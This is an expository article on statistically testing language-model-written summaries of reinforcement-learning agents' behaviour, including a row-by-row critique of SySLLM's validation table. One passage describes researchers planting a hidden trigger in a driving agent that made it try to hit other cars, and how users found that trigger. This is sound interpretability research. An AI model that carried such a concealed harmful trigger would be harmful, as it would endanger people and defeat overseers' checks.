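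Evergreen's remaining errors came from mislabelled records, which matter most for exact counts and close rankings. They can also make true claims about every record look false. For example, none of one restaurant's 1,609 reviews mentioned vegan options, but a model that mislabelled 1% of them would produce 16 false counterexamples. In one experiment with a weaker model, Evergreen accepted this claim when it stopped early but rejected it after processing every review.

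The score of 0.94 is somewhat inflated. Lee and colleagues supplied the thresholds for vague words, such as at least two for "multiple" and at least 20% positive and 20% negative for a "mixed bag". The reference answers also came from a version of Evergreen, which used hand-written queries and had three strong models vote on each label. But a person who checked 104 of these labels agreed with 98% of them.

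Gridworld data should be easier to label than reviews, because a few lines of code can determine exactly whether a wall is in front of the agent. Language models can now write the queries reliably, so the main source of error is likely to be the definition of the claim.

### Searching trajectories for sequences of events

Order matters for many claims about agents. Counting walls and left turns separately would not show whether the turns came at the walls. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order, with operators such as "always", "next", "eventually" and "until". With $G$ for "always", a strict version of the right-wall claim is

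$$G(\text{wall ahead} \rightarrow \neg\,\text{turn right})$$

This means at every step, if there is a wall ahead, the agent does not turn right. A single right turn at a wall makes the formula false, so it can test a claim about what the agent "always" does, but testing a claim about what it "usually" does requires counting how often it turns right at walls.

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that searches an agent's recorded episodes for clips matching a temporal query. An expert first writes a function for each basic condition, such as whether a car is in lane 1 or behind another car. The user then describes how the clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the system turns that description into a formula.

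The researchers initially let people write queries in their own words, but many were too ambiguous to use. For the game Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and a river, one person wrote "The Frog takes time before jumping on a log." A computer can't check this unless the length of time is specified. The final version has drop-down menus instead.

In one test, 38 people with no training in logic matched queries to clips or descriptions. About 90% chose correctly on four of the six questions, where guessing would have given 25%. About 90% of the wrong answers came from confusing being behind a car with being in front of one, or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. A checker could make either mistake when translating a summary into a query, and the query would still run and return clips.

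Amitai and colleagues also built a faulty driving agent that started trying to hit other cars once it was in lane 2 with a car directly below it on the screen. One participant suspected this combination and searched for clips of it. The participant then searched for clips with a car below in other lanes, and tested whether lane 2 alone was enough. These extra searches provided the comparison group and ruled out the simpler explanations that the lane alone or the car below alone triggered the behaviour.

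Four of the eight people who used ASQ-IT identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The groups were very small, and the HIGHLIGHTS group had started with better guesses. One person in that group complained that even 100 videos wouldn't help "because I need to refute".

ASQ-IT can only search for conditions that someone has defined. Several participants wanted to ask about speed and distance from other cars, which the menus did not include. Methods that learn rules directly from behaviour can have the same limitation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) measures how well learned rules match an agent's actions, but the learning starts from conditions a user has defined. If the user leaves out "wall on the right", no rule can include that condition, even if the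 agent follows a wall on its right in every episode.

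## When a number supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it untested

Even a precisely defined and carefully counted number may not show whether a claim is true. An agent that follows the wall until it finds a key can succeed as often as one that heads straight for the key. A high success rate therefore supports one description over the other only if it is more probable under that description.

### The likelihood ratio

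A rival explanation is a different account of the same behaviour. The likelihood ratio divides the probability of a result if the claim is true by its probability if the rival is true:

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{rival})}$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* gives the law of likelihood, which compares the probability of the data under a claim with their probability under a rival. A ratio above 1 supports the claim over the rival, and the size of the ratio measures how strongly. Because only the ratio matters, a low probability under one strategy is not by itself evidence against that strategy. Any exact list of 500 episode lengths, for example, is extremely improbable whatever strategy the agent follows.

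To take some illustrative figures, suppose that 90% of agents that head for the key have a high success rate, as do 80% of agents that follow the wall. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Someone who thought the two descriptions equally likely beforehand should now give the key-seeking one a probability of 53%. On a scale that the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, adapts from Harold Jeffreys, a ratio between 1 and 3 is merely "anecdotal" evidence, and strong evidence starts at 10. (These labels are rough. Ian Hacking, who formulated the law, came to doubt that a given ratio means the same thing in every application, according to *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022).)

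Whether the agent moves towards the key is a much better test. In a room without inner walls, every forward move takes the agent either one tile closer to the key or one tile further away, counting along rows and columns. An agent that heads for the key might get closer on 90% of its forward moves, and a wall-follower on 50%. These figures are also illustrative. Moves in the same episode tend to resemble each other, so a checker picks one at random from each of 20 episodes, before the agent has the key. If 18 of the 20 moves took the agent closer, the ratio is

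$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{18}\times\left(\frac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^{2}\approx 1{,}570$$

If only 14 had done so, the ratio would have been 0.24, or about 4 to 1 in favour of wall-following. By contrast, a high success rate would have given a ratio of 1.1, and a low one 0.5.

Neither description implies an exact success rate. The goal-directed agent succeeded in about 465 of 500 episodes, or 93%, but a wall-follower in a small room might well do the same. The result would favour heading for the key by about 18 trillion to one if 0.9 and 0.8 were the exact chances of success in each episode. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, some statisticians accept a likelihood ratio only if both hypotheses give precise probabilities. The probability of a result under a vague hypothesis depends on how likely each precise version of the hypothesis is, and people can disagree about that.

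The choice of rival hypothesis matters just as much. In Mayo's example, someone sees one white swan and compares "90% of swans are white" with "all swans are black". The likelihood ratio in favour of the first claim is infinite, but one white swan doesn't show that 90% of swans are white. Comparing a trained agent with a random one has the same weakness. A success rate of 0.93 is overwhelming evidence that the Unlock agent doesn't act at random, but an agent that just follows walls doesn't act at random either.

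### Three verdicts

A checker can reach one of three verdicts about a claim:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The result is much more probable under the claim than under any serious rival |
| Refuted | The result is much less probable under the claim than under a serious rival |
| Untested | The result is about equally probable either way |

"Much more" could mean a ratio of at least 10, and "much less" a ratio of at most 1/10. The checker should choose these cut-offs in advance, for the same reason they should define "frequently" in advance.

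When people write that a metric is "consistent with" a description, they often mean that the description is untested. The phrase means only that the description doesn't rule the number out. A success rate of 0.93 is consistent with following either wall and with heading straight for the key, but at most one of these descriptions can be true of the agent.

*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses similar labels for claims about language-model agents. Models called scouts read a sample of the agents' logs and propose claims. Other models, called investigators, test each claim on every log and label it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. Separating proposal from testing improves on summaries that nobody checks, but "inconclusive" can describe two problems. If 14 of 20 moves took the agent closer to the key, the ratio of 4 to 1 is too weak for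 a verdict, and more episodes would probably settle the question. If the measurement comes out the same under both descriptions, more episodes won't help, and the checker has to measure something else.

### Whether the test would have caught a false claim

Mayo argues that data are evidence for a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test. This means that the data agree with the claim and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. In the illustrative case, a high success rate agrees with the claim that the agent heads for the key. But 80% of wall-followers would have passed too, so the test had only a one-in-five chance of exposing one. The test based on forward moves was far more severe, because a wall-follower has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting closer to the key on 18 or more of 20 moves.

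Severity also shows how strong a claim a result supports. The agent got closer on 18 of the 20 sampled moves (90%), but the true share could be lower. For each claim that the true share is above some value, the table gives the chance of counting fewer than 18 such moves if the share were exactly that value.

| Claim about the true share | Severity |
|---|---|
| More than 60% | 0.996 |
| More than 70% | 0.96 |
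| More than 80% | 0.79 |
| More than 90% | 0.32 |

The data are good evidence that the agent gets closer on more than 70% of its forward moves, and poor evidence that it does so on more than 90%. Mayo recommends reporting at least one claim that the data don't warrant, which here would be "more than 90%".

Severe testing requires the probability of the data if the claim is false, but *The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing* (2022) points out that Mayo gives no general way to calculate it. This is a serious problem for a claim such as "the agent heads for the key". If that claim is false, the agent could be following the wall, heading for the door, circling the room or doing something nobody has thought of, and each behaviour has its own probability of producing the data.

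Mayo tests narrow claims whose denial is also precise. "More than 70%" is false only if the share is 70% or less, so the calculation is straightforward. But the share of moves doesn't by itself establish the agent's strategy, and Mayo lists wrongly linking measurements to substantive claims as one of the main mistakes in testing. For example, an agent that heads for the door would also move towards the key whenever the key was on the way. A checker could rule this out by using only layouts with the key and the door on opposite sides of the agent.

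### Claims that two things are the same

A summary might state that an agent performs equally well whether the key starts near or far away. Suppose it succeeds in 48 of 50 episodes with a near key and 43 of 50 with a far one. The 95% interval for the difference in success rate runs from about −1 to 21 percentage points. This includes zero, so a standard test would find no significant difference, but the agent failed more than three times as often with the far key.

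Lakens (2017) warns in *Equivalence Tests* that researchers often conclude an effect is absent because their test found nothing significant. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original: a small enough evaluation cannot detect any difference.

An equivalence test checks whether a difference is too small to matter, since no sample can show that it is exactly zero. The researcher chooses a margin, $\delta$, and runs two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference of $\delta$ or more and the other to reject a difference of $-\delta$ or less. If each test has a 5% error rate, both reject when the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between $-\delta$ and $\delta$.

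The margin should reflect what people care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine, where patients with back pain mark their pain on a 100 mm line. They start to describe themselves as slightly better when the mark moves by about 9 mm, so researchers can treat smaller differences as negligible. For Unlock, the margin might be three percentage points in success rate or two steps in episode length.

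*When One Step Is Enough* (Sujit, Nunziante and colleagues, 2026) uses equivalence tests to compare two ways of running the same robot policy. One computes each action in a single pass through the network, and the other refines it over several. The equivalence margin was three percentage points, rescaled for one metric that isn't a percentage. Of 36 comparisons in simulation, 23 showed the two methods to be equivalent, 6 showed a difference and 7 were inconclusive. For one model, FLOWER, the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.4 to 4.6 points. The interval excludes zero, so there is probably a difference, but it could be smaller or larger than the margin.

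Tests on a real robot arm show why equal averages are weak evidence of equal behaviour. Across four kitchen tasks, the model π0.5 succeeded in 79.0% of trials with several passes and 78.5% with one. But with several passes it was better at closing an oven (87% against 74%) and apparently worse at opening one (63% against 73%).

The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant difference as important. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests language models on puzzles in English and Korean, found a difference between the languages for four models. None of these differences was larger than 4.8 points, well within the chosen margin of 10.

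Equivalence tests need a lot of data. If the Unlock agent succeeds 93% of the time in each of two situations, a checker would need about 1,240 episodes from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the two rates are within three percentage points of each other. With SySLLM's 50 logged episodes, no claim of equal success rates could pass.

### When a true description looks false

A low success rate doesn't necessarily refute a description of what an agent was trained to do. Admoni and colleagues trained both their short-sighted and goal-directed Unlock agents to open the door in as few steps as possible. A summary that gave this as the short-sighted agent's aim would be accurate, even though the agent is slow and often fails because it can't see far.

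A short time limit can have the same effect, because a slow but systematic search then counts as a failure. A metric can also measure something other than the agent's goal. The "search" agents in Zhang and colleagues' rescue simulation would look incompetent if judged by how quickly they reached victims, although "explores first" describes them accurately.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 trajectories from 19 coding agents that tried to fix the same 500 software bugs. Twelve bugs needed only a small change to a single file, yet no agent fixed any of them. The best agent found the right file all 12 times and edited it 10 times. In one case, a plotting program doubled a figure's resolution each time someone saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent understood the doubling but tried to prevent it in the display code, when the solution was to change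 three lines in the code that saves the figure. A summary that said the agent was good at locating bugs would be accurate for these tasks, even though its success rate on them is zero.

In each of these cases, the metric contradicts the description only under an added assumption, such as that the task is easy for any agent with the right strategy. If the metric and the description don't match, the assumption may be wrong rather than the description. It's safer to test the claimed behaviour directly, for example by counting how often the agent opens the right file.

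A high success rate doesn't show that an agent works methodically. *Failure as a Process* (2026) describes research which found that many successful runs by coding agents were "Lucky Passes", achieved by brittle trial and error.

### Comparing one agent with another

The 80% figure for wall-followers was made up, but a checker could measure the real one by writing a simple wall-following program and running it in Unlock. If the program opened the door in only 30% of episodes, the trained agent's 93% success rate would be strong evidence that the agent does something better than the program does. If the program succeeded in 90%, the agent's success rate would be almost no evidence about its strategy.

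Comparisons are most informative when the agents differ in only one respect. The two trained Unlock agents were designed to differ only in their field of view, so the gap between their success rates supports the claim that seeing further helps. Differences between training runs could account for some of that gap.

Coding agents allow a similar comparison, because each consists of a language model and a framework, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared two frameworks, OpenHands and SWE-agent, using the same model in both. The choice of framework made a difference of 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 with the newer Claude 4 Sonnet. An explanation that credits the OpenHands agent's success to its detailed instructions is therefore plausible for the older model, but the newer one does nearly as well without them.

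Running both agents in the same layouts also helps, because neither gets an easier set. Suppose two agents have the same result in 460 of 500 layouts, while one alone succeeds in 30 and the other alone in 10. Their success rates differ by four percentage points. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which ignores the layouts where the agents had the same result.

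### Splitting one agent's episodes by result

If an agent succeeds because of a particular behaviour, that behaviour should be more common in its successful episodes than in its failures. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), agents that used software tools retried the same failed tool after about 47% of errors, whether or not the episode eventually succeeded. Someone who read only the failed episodes might easily have blamed the retries for the failures.

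*Autonomous Self-Explanation of Behavior for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fukuchi, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of splitting episodes by reward. It used Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent fires a rocket's engines to land it gently on a pad, and moved the pad between left, centre and right. At each step, a formula standing in for a human expert told the agent to "fall to the left" if the rocket was to the right of the pad, "fall to the right" if it was to the left, and "fall straight down" otherwise. The researchers wanted the agent to reuse these phrases to explain its own behaviour. To learn what a phrase meant, their system used the rocket's movements after that instruction in high-reward episodes, because the researchers assumed the agent was more likely to have followed instructions in those episodes.

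They checked the assumption by comparing the top 25% of episodes by total reward with the rest. For two of the instructions, "fall to the left" and "fall straight down", they plotted how far the rocket moved sideways over the next 60 time steps. They did this for a half-trained agent that landed successfully 63.3% of the time and a better one that did so 83.3% of the time. The rocket's movement matched the instructions more often in the high-reward episodes, mainly for the weaker agent.

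This is fairly weak evidence. Fukuchi and colleagues presented it as a histogram with averages, without a statistical test. More importantly, the reward depended partly on the rocket's distance from the pad, and the instructions were to move towards the pad, so following them tended to raise the reward by definition. The agent also received the pad's location directly, so the comparison can't distinguish an agent that followed the instructions from one that ignored them and flew to the pad.

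Even when the reward doesn't include the behaviour, splitting episodes by result shows only a correlation. Something else, such as an easy layout, might cause both the behaviour and the success. Suppose an agent always succeeds in easy layouts and succeeds 70% of the time in hard ones, whether or not it takes a direct route:

| Layouts | Direct route | Indirect route |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 90 of 90 succeed | 10 of 10 succeed |
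| 100 hard | 7 of 10 succeed | 63 of 90 succeed |
| All 200 | 97 of 100 succeed | 73 of 100 succeed |

Direct routes make no difference to the success rate in either kind of layout. Overall, the success rate is 97% with direct routes and 73% without them only because the agent takes direct routes more often when the layout is easy.

Task difficulty can reverse the correlation between episode length and success. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that coding agents' failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found the same pattern for all 19 of their agents, but it reversed when they compared different agents on the same task. The successful agents then took more steps on average (44.0 against 39.6), and successful runs were longer in 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Hard tasks take longer and cause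 more failures, so each agent's failed runs tend to be long. Better agents may also tend to work for longer, which could explain the result within tasks. Neither comparison shows that taking more steps helps or hurts.

If an agent chooses its actions with some randomness, a checker can run it many times from the same starting layout in a gridworld, so differences in layout can't explain why some runs succeed. But the outcome can still affect how often a behaviour appears. Failed Unlock episodes are much longer than successful ones, so the agent is more likely to do almost anything at least once in a failed episode. Counting only the first ten steps avoids this problem. To find out whether the behaviour causes success, the checker has to change the behaviour or the environment and see what happens.

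### Testing many claims at once

If a long summary makes 20 false claims and each has a 5% chance of passing its test, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Conversely, if a summary makes ten correct numerical claims and the checker compares each with a separate 95% interval, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem wrong. Both calculations assume that the tests are independent, but tests of success rate, episode length and reward are not.

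There are several standard corrections. Each uses the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as favourable to the claim if the claim were false. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of claims. Holm's method starts with the smallest p-value and divides by the number of claims still left, stopping at the first failure. Both keep the chance of accepting even one false claim below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient, because it aims to keep the average share of false claims among the accepted ones below 5%. It finds the largest p-value that is within its limit and accepts that claim and all those above it in the list. For five claims with made-up p-values, the limits are:

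| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Bonferroni accepts one claim, Holm two and Benjamini–Hochberg four. Benjamini–Hochberg is reasonable for choosing which claims to investigate further, but a summary that people will rely on for safety should use a stricter method.

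These corrections don't help if the p-values are wrong. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) compares methods for predicting an agent's goal from part of its path. Of its 40 tests, 21 were still significant after Holm's correction. The tests treated all the episodes as independent, although they came from 15 agents with about 32 episodes each. The paper describes the resulting error as slight, but its size depends on how similar each agent's episodes are. If results from the same agent had a correlation of just 0.1, the true standard error would be about twice the calculated one.

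A language model that looks for patterns in a log with thousands of steps will find some that arose by chance. Testing the resulting claims on the same log is like drawing a target around bullet holes, a comparison Mayo uses for this kind of search. Some statisticians reply that the likelihood ratio is the same whether someone thought of the hypothesis before or after seeing the data, and that far-fetched hypotheses should start with a low probability. Mayo answers that the problem is the test, which had little chance of exposing a false claim, and not how believable the claim is. A checker doesn't need to settle this dispute, because testing the claims on new episodes satisfies both sides, and new episodes take very little compute to run in a gridworld.

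Episodes are so easy to run that a checker might be tempted to keep running them until a claim passes. With an ordinary significance test, this will eventually produce a significant result even if there is no effect. The checker should therefore fix the number of episodes in advance or use a test that allows for repeated looks at the data.

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, combined several of these safeguards to describe how modifying a language model changes its behaviour. One model compared about 20 pairs of responses from the original and modified versions and wrote a description of how they differed. Another model scored new responses by how well they fitted the description, without being told which version had produced them. The researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method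 to the results.

On one set of prompts, an average of 108 of 135 proposed differences survived when the model had been extensively retrained on examples of reasoning. Only 41 of 135 survived when the change was a narrower edit to the model's knowledge, although the proposals came from the same procedure. Some of the surviving proposals described small differences. For the weakest one in the retraining comparison, the scores put a pair of responses, one from each version, in the right order only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

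## A published check examined row by row

Admoni and colleagues published a table that pairs a claim about each of six agents with that agent's measured results. They call the match "quantitative alignment", and their caption describes the claims as validated. A number supports a claim only if it would probably have been different under a rival explanation. By that standard, the results support parts of the claims in four rows and leave the rest untested.

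| Agent | SySLLM's claim | Results cited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | Turns toward nearest key or door | Success 0.93, mean length 20.25 | Untested |
| Unlock, random | No clear strategy | Success 0.00, maximum length | Untested, though true by design |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Avoids obstacles, occasional inefficiency | Success 1.00, higher variance in length | Avoidance supported, inefficiency untested |
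| Lava Gap | Jumps gap consistently | Success 1.00, mean length 10.82 | Supported if "jumps" means "passes through" |
| Crafter, resource-collecting | Focused and survival-oriented, unlocks early achievements | Reward 10.43, 11.33 achievements | Early achievements supported, survival untested |
| Crafter, random | Sporadic, incoherent progression | Reward 1.39, 2.29 achievements | Lack of progress supported, incoherence untested |

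Admoni and colleagues present these rows as illustrative case studies, and their main evidence is an expert evaluation and a study with 192 users. They also released their code, so others can collect the missing measurements. But they write that the metrics "support or refute" each claim, and they conclude from the examples that such summaries can be faithful accounts of a policy, both of which are stronger statements than illustrative examples can justify.

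The table leaves out three of the paper's nine agents. One of them, the Red-Blue Doors agent, would have made the strongest row, because it can succeed only by opening the red door first, which is the behaviour SySLLM's summary describes.

### Does the agent turn towards the nearest key?

Admoni and colleagues say that the goal-directed agent's success rate and shorter episodes support the claim that it turns towards the nearest key or door. But an agent that followed the wall might succeed just as often.

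The shorter episodes don't establish whether the agent heads for the key either. SySLLM's summary of the short-sighted agent contains much the same claim, that it manoeuvres towards keys and doors and uses them correctly, but that agent's episodes average 44.43 steps, more than twice as long. If both lengths are compatible with heading for the key, length is a poor test of whether an agent does so.

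The word "nearest" can't be tested in Unlock because the room has only one key and one door. In tasks with several keys, an agent may well follow some other rule. Heist, a game from the Procgen collection, has up to three keys, which the agent must collect in the order blue, green, red to open locks on the way to a gem. *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that one trained agent still went for the blue key first about 93% of the time after researchers removed the barriers, even though it could then go straight to the gem.

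A summary might easily have described that agent as heading for the nearest key, especially if the blue key was often the closest. The agent's success rate in the normal game would not have shown the error. Testing which rule the agent follows requires layouts in which another key is closer than the blue one.

### An agent with no clear strategy

An agent that spun on the spot, walked to a corner and stayed there, or patrolled the room without touching the key would have the same results as the random Unlock agent. Each of these agents has a clear strategy, but not one aimed at opening the door.

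The claim is still true, but the researchers know this from having programmed the agent to choose actions at random, not from the metrics.

The log allows a much better test. Fifty episodes of 70 steps contain 3,500 actions, so an agent that picks uniformly from six actions should take each one about 583 times. For any one action, the count should fall between 540 and 627 in about 95% of logs. An agent that cycled through the six actions in a fixed order would also pass this test, so the checker should also train a simple model to predict the next action from the current observation and the last few actions, then try it on new episodes. The model would be right about one time in six for the random agent and nearly always for an agent that spins or cycles.

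SySLLM deserves some credit here. In Zhang and colleagues' rescue experiment, GPT-4 wrongly assumed that agents were doing what their mission suggested. SySLLM's prompt also states the goal, but the language model did not invent a strategy for the random agent. The repeated failures in the log may have been enough to steer it away from that mistake.

### Moving obstacles

In Dynamic Obstacles, the agent crosses a room to reach a goal while blue balls move around. Hitting a ball ends the episode in failure. A success rate that rounds to 1.00 means at most two failures in 500 episodes. Even if an agent that ignored the balls hit one in only 2% of episodes, it would have just a 0.3% chance of doing this well. The success rate is therefore strong evidence that the agent avoids obstacles.

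"Occasional inefficiency" is another matter. The evidence cited is "higher variance in length", but the paper doesn't give a variance of episode length for any agent, or specify what this one is higher than. A reader can estimate the spread from the rewards. This agent never fails, so its reward depends only on episode length, and a standard deviation of 0.06 in reward corresponds to about five steps:

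$$SD(L) = \frac{0.06 \times 70}{0.9} \approx 4.7$$

The same calculation gives a standard deviation of about two steps for the Lava Gap agent. It is about 14 steps for the goal-directed Unlock agent, because a few of its episodes run to the time limit, and about 19 for the short-sighted one. The Dynamic Obstacles agent's episode lengths therefore vary more than the Lava Gap agent's and much less than the two trained Unlock agents'. "Higher" is correct when comparing the two agents that always succeed, but wrong for most other comparisons.

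Variance in episode length is a poor measure of inefficiency. An agent that wasted five steps in every episode could have no variance, while an efficient agent would have some because the balls get in its way more often in some episodes than in others.

SySLLM's longer summary describes the inefficiency as "unnecessary turns" when there are many obstacles nearby. In the standard version of the task, the agent can only turn left, turn right or move forward, so it can wait for a ball to pass only by turning. Some turns that look unnecessary may therefore be well-timed waits. A checker could count how many of the agent's turns happen with no ball within two tiles and no need to change direction. If there were hardly any, that would be evidence against the claim.

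### Jumping over lava

The claim that the Lava Gap agent "jumps gap consistently" is false if taken literally. The Farama Foundation's documentation lists turning left, turning right and moving forward as the three usable actions for this task, so the agent walks through the gap.

"Jumps gap" may just be the researchers' own loose shorthand, since the longer list of points from the same summary doesn't mention a jump and includes only the statement that the agent "consistently avoids lava". If it means "gets through the gap", the success rate confirms it, because the goal is on the other side of the lava. But then the claim adds almost nothing to the success rate.

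The rewards also support the word "consistently". Touching the lava ends the episode with a reward of zero. With a mean reward of 0.90, even one such episode in 500 would raise the standard deviation to at least 0.04. The reported standard deviation is 0.02, so the agent apparently never touched the lava.

The mean episode length of 10.82 steps matters for a claim about efficiency, but only alongside the size of the map. It would be close to perfect on the largest of the three standard maps, where the shortest route takes 9 to 11 steps depending on where the gap is, but poor on the smallest, where the shortest route takes 5 to 7. It has no bearing on whether the agent gets through.

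### Survival in Crafter

Crafter has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond, and many depend on others. To collect stone, for example, an agent needs a wooden pickaxe, which requires wood and a table. An average of 11.33 achievements would be almost impossible without the early ones, so it supports the claim that the resource-collecting agent unlocks them.

Neither that count nor the reward is much evidence for "survival-oriented". The reward is just the count minus the 0.9 that an agent loses by dying, so both Crafter agents must have died in nearly every episode.

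The table omits the most relevant metric, how long each agent stayed alive. After training, the resource-collecting agent lasted an average of 234.6 steps, about 43% longer than the random agent's 164.4. The game allows 10,000 steps by default. Surviving for so little of the game is a weak result for a strategy built around survival, but it doesn't refute the claim, because an agent can try to survive and fail.

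A rival explanation is that the agent pursues achievements, and drinks, eats and sleeps only when doing so earns one. Drinking, eating a cow and waking up after sleep each count as an achievement the first time. An agent that pursued only achievements would still do all three, and its achievement count would be just as high. To compare the explanations, a checker could look at what the agent does after its first drink. If the agent also acts to survive, it should go to water more often when its drink level is low than when it is full.

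*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* also argues for looking beyond reward. It uses methods from neuroscience and animal behaviour research to study agents in ForageWorld, a simulated world with predators and food patches that run out.

The random Crafter agent's 2.29 achievements show a lack of progress but not incoherence, because an agent that collected a sapling, slept, woke up and then stood still would score about the same.

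Since the random agent's policy is known, a reader can check some of the longer summary's claims with arithmetic. The agent picks uniformly from 17 actions, six of which make tools, so it tries to make a tool on 35% of its turns, nearly always without the materials, as the summary describes. But the summary also mentions "high frequencies" of the action that does nothing, which the agent chooses 6% of the time, as often as any other. That claim is wrong unless the log also counted actions that had no effect. The reward and the achievement count could not have shown which of these claims was right.

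### Results the language model had already seen

SySLLM's log includes rewards and step numbers, so the "15–25 steps" in the goal-directed agent's summary may come directly from the log. Successful episodes average 16.5 steps, with a standard deviation of about five, and a log of 50 episodes should contain about 46 of them. Averaging their lengths would give between 15 and 18 steps for about 95% of logs. A figure obtained this way would almost always look accurate, even if the model could not correctly describe how the agent finds the key.

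This is a form of leakage, in which information about the answer reaches the system that is supposed to work it out. Leakage can also affect claims without numbers. A model given 50 episodes without any reward can write "no clear strategy" without using any information about the agent's actions, and one given a long run of quick successes can safely write "efficient". Comparing those words with the success rate is then circular, because the words were based on the same outcomes.

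Measuring the metrics on fresh episodes is good practice because it can expose a pattern that appeared in the logged episodes by chance. But it can't expose copying, because the same agent produces both sets of episodes and their averages will be similar.

Removing the reward column would help but wouldn't be enough, because the model could still count the steps in each episode and identify successes by the blank next action. A stricter test would also remove the step numbers and show the model only the opening steps of each episode, before the outcome is clear. But the model then couldn't describe what the agent does later, such as how it behaves at the door.

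A checker could also falsify the rewards. For example, the checker could give the language model the goal-directed agent's real observations and actions, cut off before the door opens, with every reward set to zero and a note that all the episodes failed. If the new summary still described an agent that heads for the key, the model would probably be using the actions. If it described confused wandering instead, the model would be inferring the strategy from the score. The reverse test would add high rewards to the random agent's log.

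### Swapping the summaries

A swapped-summary control compares each agent's summary with another agent's results. If the summary fits those results equally well, the original match was no evidence that it described the right agent. Admoni and colleagues did not run this control, but anyone can try a rough version with their published figures for Unlock. The claims below come from the three agents' summaries, without the step counts:

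| Claim | Goal-directed agent (0.93, 20.25 steps) | Short-sighted agent (0.77, 44.43 steps) | Random agent (0.00, 70 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns toward nearest key or door (goal-directed) | Fits | Fits | Poor fit |
| Follows a right-wall method (short-sighted) | Fits | Fits | Poor fit |
| No clear strategy (random) | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits |

Swapping the two trained agents' claims doesn't affect the match, which disappears only when one of the agents is random. The Crafter rows pass the control in the same limited way. Swapping their claims would produce an obvious mismatch, but these rows compare a trained agent with a random one.

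Some claims fail the control even without metrics, because SySLLM made them about both agents. It described the short-sighted agent's decisions as "heavily influenced by its immediate field of vision", and used the same phrase in the sample summary of the goal-directed agent, which had a much wider view. The prompt told the model to work out the agent's field of vision, so both summaries would be expected to mention it. The summaries of both Crafter agents also include a point headed "Predictable Behavior".

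A proper version of the control would have a judge match the summaries, with all numbers removed, to the sets of results without knowing which agent each summary describes. Three summaries can be matched to three agents in six ways. A judge who guessed would get all three right one time in six, so even a perfect score would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With four agents there are 24 ways, and the chance of guessing them all falls to 4.2%. A study therefore needs at least four agents in the same task, and the paper has three in Unlock and two in Crafter. Using several judges wouldn't solve this, because they would all be judging the same few summaries.

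The agents should also have similar success rates but different strategies. Otherwise a judge could match a flattering summary to a high score without considering strategy. For agents like these, a judge given only outcome metrics would probably have to guess. If the judge did better with counts of turns and moves from the trajectories, that would show that the summaries contain information about strategy.

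### The experts' evaluation

The expert evaluation avoids part of the leakage problem because the experts wrote their summaries from videos and didn't see SySLLM's log. The experts were six graduate students, three assigned to each agent, and they followed the same guidelines as the language model.

Recall is the share of an expert's points that SySLLM's summary also contains. Precision is the share of SySLLM's points that the experts accepted. Averaged over eight agents, recall was 0.840 and precision 0.839.

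| Agent | Recall | Lowest and highest recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock, goal-directed | 0.687 | 0.500–0.917 | 0.864 |
| Unlock, short-sighted | 0.878 | 0.800–1.000 | 0.839 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 0.739 | 0.583–0.833 | 0.769 |
| Lava Gap | 0.794 | 0.667–0.929 | 0.811 |
| Red-Blue Doors | 0.871 | 0.857–0.900 | 0.834 |
| Crossing | 0.914 | 0.750–1.000 | 0.795 |
| Crafter, resource-collecting | 0.931 | 0.917–0.938 | 0.871 |
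| Crafter, random | 0.902 | 0.778–1.000 | 0.929 |

Admoni and colleagues describe recall and precision as consistently above 0.8, which is true of the overall averages but not of every agent. Recall also depends heavily on the expert. SySLLM's summary of the goal-directed agent covered half of one expert's points and 92% of another's.

Recall is a stricter test of SySLLM than precision. For recall, the experts wrote their points without seeing SySLLM's summary, so an overlap means that two observers noticed the same thing independently, though the shared guidelines must have helped by telling both what to look for. For precision, the researchers showed the experts any points in the summary that the experts had not mentioned and asked whether they agreed. It's easier to agree with a plausible statement about a video than to come up with it, and an expert can't confirm much about an agent's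 usual behaviour from two minutes of footage.

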